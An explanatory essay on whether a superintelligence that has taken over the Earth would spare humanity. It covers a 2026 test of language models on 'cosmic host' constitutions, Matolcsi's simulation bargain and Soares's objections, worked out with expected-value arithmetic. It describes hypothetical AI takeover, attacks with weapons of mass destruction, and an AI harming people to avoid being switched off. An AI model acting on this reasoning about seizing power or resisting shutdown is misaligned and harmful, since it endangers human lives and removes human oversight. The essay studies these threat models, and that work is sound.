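No observation could confirm that a civilisation beyond contact exists, much less reveal its norms. Researchers can, however, test how current AI systems reason when told about such agents. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, began with an imaginary debate between six ethical delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one for the cosmic host. The delegates drew up constitutions for a superintelligence, with the cosmic delegate's voting weight varying from 0 to 90 per cent. The project then gave language models these constitutions and 30 moral dilemmas to resolve, in which cosmic norms conflicted with more familiar values.

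Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18 per cent of the time with no constitution and 35 per cent with the most cosmic one. The same change moved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points. Another constitution, which left out aliens and simulations and instructed the models to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents, moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the cosmic constitution did. Gemini may therefore have been responding to the logic of correlated choice, but this version also dropped an instruction to put the prevention of severe suffering first, which could explain part of the difference.

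The project also used 81 questions that distinguish evidential from causal reasoning. The cosmic constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards evidential answers and Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, 12 points. Opus 4.5 hardly became more cosmic in the moral dilemmas, so a model can adopt evidential decision theory without accepting the argument for cosmic norms that builds on it.

Most of these results come from only three runs, and language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction and myth. A model that picks the cosmic answer may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. Its choices are evidence of how training and instructions affect its answers, but they cannot show whether a superintelligence that examined the arguments itself would find them convincing.

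## Whether possible stronger agents would restrain a superintelligence

A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would have little to fear from the people on it. It might still spare them in case someone stronger was watching. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The superintelligence gives some probability to agents stronger than itself, such as simulators or older civilisations.
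2. These agents are more likely to reward it for treating weaker beings well than for treating them badly.
3. The possible reward is much larger than the cost of restraint.
4. The superintelligence makes decisions in a way that responds to such a reward.

### How small a chance would be enough

Suppose a superintelligence expects to control a hundred billion stars, and sparing humanity means giving up one of them, a 10⁻¹¹ share of its resources. A stronger agent might reward this restraint with a 10⁻³ share, or a hundred million stars. If the system values every star equally and the probability of the reward is *p*, restraint has the higher expected value when *p* × 10⁻³ > 10⁻¹¹, so *p* only has to exceed 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

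Here *p* is the chance that sparing people earns the reward minus the chance that destroying them does. Suppose a superintelligence puts the first chance at one in a million, a hundred times the threshold. If it puts the second at 0.995 in a million, *p* is only 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the threshold, and sparing people is no longer worth a star. If destroying people is more likely to earn the reward than sparing them, *p* is negative, and the superintelligence has a reason to destroy people that it would otherwise have lacked.

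The rewards may also differ in size. A one-in-a-million chance of a 10⁻³ share is worth 10⁻⁹ of everything. An agent that rewarded ruthlessness with a tenth of everything would offer more in expectation, even if it were only a fiftieth as likely to exist.

Other demands lower *p* only if they conflict with sparing people, and many don't. If some simulators want a gold obelisk the size of a moon, the system can build one and still spare people. But simulators might instead reward whichever AI achieved its own goals most fully, and an AI that left a star to people would fall slightly short.

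### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term *anthropic capture* for the idea that an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation would try to behave as its simulators want. This would give people some influence over the AI even if they failed to give it good goals. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007.

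In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) looked for a similar fallback in case the best ways of giving an AI good values proved too hard. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed, described how a creative use of acausal trade might then make an acceptable outcome more likely.

Matolcsi proposes that if people build a safe superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build AI. Whenever an unsafe AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, they would watch what it does. The AI passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people alone, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated. An AI that passes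 gets ten real planets, and one that fails gets at best a server to run on.

An AI that took over the real Earth would not know whether it was there or in one of these simulations. If it spared people, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated. If *s* is the probability of such a simulation, sparing people gains the AI more than it loses on average when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. This threshold is far higher than 10⁻⁸ because the possible gain is only ten times the possible loss.

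Matolcsi thinks an AI would take this possibility seriously, because the descendants of people on Earth would have an obvious interest in the moment when AI nearly destroyed humanity. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI could read it as evidence that someone means to carry it out.

One objection is that most simulations would probably contain obvious signs of being simulated, and our world does not seem to. Suppose an AI starts with even odds that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations, and thinks nine in ten of them would contain a sign it could spot. If it finds none, the odds that it is in a simulation fall to 1 to 10, at which the offer breaks even. But simulators who wanted to fool a young AI would try to leave no signs, and Matolcsi adds that they could tamper with its senses or even its thoughts.

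### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised earlier versions of the idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Some people had hoped that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would share the universe out of a general spirit of cooperation. Soares answers that such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, which requires the other side's behaviour to depend on its own. If people release a captive AI because they guess that it is 50 per cent likely to keep a promise to give them half the universe, they would also release a treacherous AI that looks the same to them, and it would keep everything.

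This is a strong objection to bargains with people today, who cannot reliably read an AI's intentions, but it does not apply to Matolcsi's simulators, who wait to see what the AI does before rewarding it.

Soares also points out that people cannot compensate an AI with part of what it gives them. An AI that hands over half the universe and later gets back a hundredth of the universe ends up with 0.51 of it, when it could have kept it all. Matolcsi agrees, so in his proposal the compensation comes from histories in which people kept control of AI. How much people in those histories can offer depends on how common the histories are. In a later discussion, Soares supposed that humanity was 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³. People in the histories where humanity succeeded could then offer everything they owned and still struggle to secure one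 star for people in the histories where it failed.

Matolcsi doubts that success is so rare. He also thinks the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, not just the histories that branch off from the present moment. If success is rare, he says, the winners can run more simulations. That would not work on an AI that values every star equally, because doubling the number of simulations halves what the winners can offer in each.

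Such an AI cares about the total budget. If people succeed with a small probability *w* and spend a fraction *b* of everything on payments, the deal is worth a star in a hundred billion when *wb* is above about 10⁻¹¹. If they spend a thousandth, they need to succeed in only one history in a hundred million. If they spend a billionth, a figure Matolcsi mentions, they need to succeed in about one in a hundred. He admits that the deal is bad for people who only want to maximise the total good in the universe, since it gives up several planets to save one. He expects enough others to pay because they don't want their friends and children to be killed.

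Soares thinks an AI would also ignore threats, because an agent that gives in to them invites more. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten an AI with torture, but he considers his plan an offer, since even an AI that refuses can retire safely to a server. Calling it an offer seems fair if the AI cares about paperclips in the outside world. An AI that cares mostly about its own power might see less difference between losing a reward and suffering a punishment.

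The most serious disagreement is about what simulators want. Soares suspects that people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well, and he sees no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi at least describes one group with a known motive, but he accepts that if many other groups were about as likely, the AI might ignore them all or obey an unfriendly one. Critics of cosmic norms argued in 2026 that some advanced civilisations may have no interest in what happens outside their own territory. This would reduce *p* without reversing it.

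### The cost of delay

A superintelligence that leaves people alone may lose more through delay than through the territory it gives up. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay in settling the universe puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. Matolcsi raises the possible loss to at most one part in a hundred million to allow for aliens who might claim territory first. At that upper bound, a year's delay loses a thousand times as much as giving up one star in a hundred billion, and the net probability needed for a 10⁻³ reward to make up for the loss rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵.

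The length of the delay depends on how the system starts. One star in a hundred billion is a tiny share of what the system expects to own eventually, but at first the Earth is nearly all it has. If its industry doubled every year and it left people half of the planet's usable resources, it would start about a year behind.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a system in a hurry might burn the living world for fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy that the same area receives from the Sun in a day. Burning it all would therefore save roughly ten days of collecting sunlight over the same area. Even at Matolcsi's higher figure, a ten-day delay would lose less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything, so a net probability of about one in four million would be enough to stop the system from burning the living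 world.

Matolcsi replies that a sensible AI would not rush anyway. It would want to be sure its probes would stay loyal before it sent them out, since it could not call them back, and it could build its factories on Mars while it worked on this. People would then delay it only if they held up the launch itself.

### Are weaker agents worth keeping?

A superintelligence might also keep people because they were useful, whether or not anyone stronger existed. Humans could probably wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. A bee that understood pollination could have predicted this. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. Even when two species have nothing to offer each other, the stronger often finds it easier to avoid the other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish.

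Optimists add that greater capability makes it easier to cooperate with people, avoid them or destroy them, so capability alone does not show which a superintelligence would choose. This is a fair point, but bees are safe only while nothing else pollinates crops more cheaply. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work.

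Trade offers less protection than it seems to. Two parties can both do better by trading than by not trading, even if one of them is better at producing everything, but the stronger party may gain more by taking the other's resources. If the farmers in a valley could sell a superintelligence goods worth 5 a year, and its own machines could produce goods worth 100 a year on the same land, it would do better to take the valley.

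People would also be unsafe if a superintelligence ignored them. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the light, but it would have to care enough to do so. Most pairs of species leave each other alone, but many of those pairs never compete for anything. A superintelligence and humanity would be more like the pairs in which the stronger species wants the weaker one's habitat.

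People might be more valuable as a source of information. They are the only known example of a technological civilisation, so studying them might help a superintelligence predict aliens or simulators. It could not undo their extinction if it later needed to know more. However, it could learn much of this from records. Soares suggests that an AI that killed everyone might scan their brains first, in case it later met aliens who would trade something for the scans. Matolcsi would give an AI two planets, instead of ten, for keeping scanned people running in a virtual world. The value of information is therefore a better reason to keep records, or a small population under observation, than to leave billions of people free.

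### Rivals as a reason to arm and hurry

The possibility of stronger agents can also make a superintelligence more aggressive, because it gives the system a reason to acquire more resources and better weapons and to prevent anyone nearby from becoming a competitor. The most urgent threat to the system may come from people, since those who have built one superintelligence can probably build another.

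Suppose that people, if left alone, had a 1 per cent chance of building a rival that would take half of everything. The system's expected loss would be 0.5 per cent of everything, vastly more than it would lose by giving up a star, so it would at least stop people from building AIs, which Matolcsi's terms allow. But if *p* were 10⁻⁴, the reward for restraint would be worth only 10⁻⁷ of everything. That could still justify giving up a star, but the system would do better to destroy people unless supervision cut the chance of a rival to below one in five million.

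The reward offers even less protection during a takeover. Matolcsi concedes that an AI racing against other AIs might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances. Suppose attacking a large country would raise the AI's chance of taking over by one percentage point, and the AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its world is real. The attack is then worth 0.5 per cent of everything to the AI, five times as much as a 10⁻³ reward that attacking would certainly forfeit. Matolcsi therefore claims only that his proposal makes total extinction less likely, not that it would prevent billions of deaths.

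Competition could also eliminate systems that devote any resources to restraint. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, describes the worry that AIs would multiply so fast that only those pursuing growth alone would survive. Millidge questions whether competition destroys all other values. Giving up one star in a hundred billion would hardly set an AI back, but losing a year at the start while its competitors doubled their resources would leave it with half as much as they had.

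Distant rivals give much less reason to hurry, because a head start of a few years makes almost no difference to a border hundreds of millions of light-years away. They do give a reason to prepare for war, but a stronger agent that was already watching might take an arsenal as a sign of bad intentions. A superintelligence might address both concerns by keeping its reserves as unused matter. Bostrom, quoted in Futurism, stresses that a superintelligence we create should "get along with these other super beings". In his paper on the cosmic host, he suggests that a newcomer might even help to end conflicts between stronger agents, though he warns that clumsy meddling could do harm or draw it into the fighting.

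### What would decide between restraint and aggression

A superintelligence whose goals are easily satisfied is the easiest to restrain. Matolcsi proposes special terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival. In a simulation, it would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, would have a 50 per cent chance if it merely spared people, and would have at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them. If the AI put the chance that it was in such a simulation at 10 per cent, sparing people would raise its overall chance of survival by at least 2.5 percentage points. Handing over power would add another 5 points, but would be worthwhile only if it lowered the AI's chance of survival in the real world by less than about 5.6 points. Such an AI has little use for people's land, so it would be most likely to harm them if it feared that they would switch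 it off.

A system's attitude to risk can make it more or less willing to show restraint. Suppose each extra star is worth less to the system than the last, so that a share *x* of everything is worth √*x*. Giving up one star in a hundred billion then lowers that value by 5 × 10⁻¹², while a 10⁻³ share is worth about 0.03 to a system that would otherwise have nothing. The net probability needed to justify giving up the star falls from 10⁻⁸ to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a system with these values would also be more averse to losing everything to a rival, and so quicker to remove anyone who might build one. A system that treated any chance below one in a million as zero would ignore probabilities this small.

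A superintelligence's decision theory matters most once it has learned whether it is in a simulation. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that causal decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, holds fixed whatever the agent cannot control. As long as an AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, both theories can recommend restraint, because its behaviour in a simulation would cause the reward. If it becomes certain that its world is real, causal decision theory gives it no further reason to spare people. Evidential decision theory still might, because the AI's choice is evidence that its simulated copies elsewhere also behave well and earn planets for the goal they share.

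Under *functional decision theory*, which Soares helped to develop, an agent chooses as though it were settling what every copy of its decision procedure does, so the theory can recommend restraint even after the AI knows that its world is real. *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects the theory's underlying standard, which judges a way of choosing by how well its users fare. In one of its examples, a player can see inside two boxes. One holds 1,000 dollars, and a predictor has usually put a million dollars in the other only if it expected the player to leave the 1,000 dollars behind. Players who leave the 1,000 dollars usually end up much richer, but *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that taking both boxes is still rational, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields 1,000 dollars more. By the same reasoning, an AI that knows its world is real should take the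 last star.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also argues that an agent that does best by the standards of a theory that allows for acausal influence will not necessarily acquire more resources than its competitors. The AIs that come to power may therefore not be ones that respond to distant rewards.

A superintelligence's beliefs about outside agents may also change as it grows. Matolcsi expects an AI to become more confident that its world is real as it spreads, because simulators would have less reason to create such a large world. Bostrom likewise notes that some self-interested reasons to respect cosmic norms depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed successor might not share. Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself to mercy early, because if it investigates its world first, it may discover that it has nothing to gain from mercy. He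 recognises, however, that it may have to work out how to change its own goals reliably before it can bind itself.
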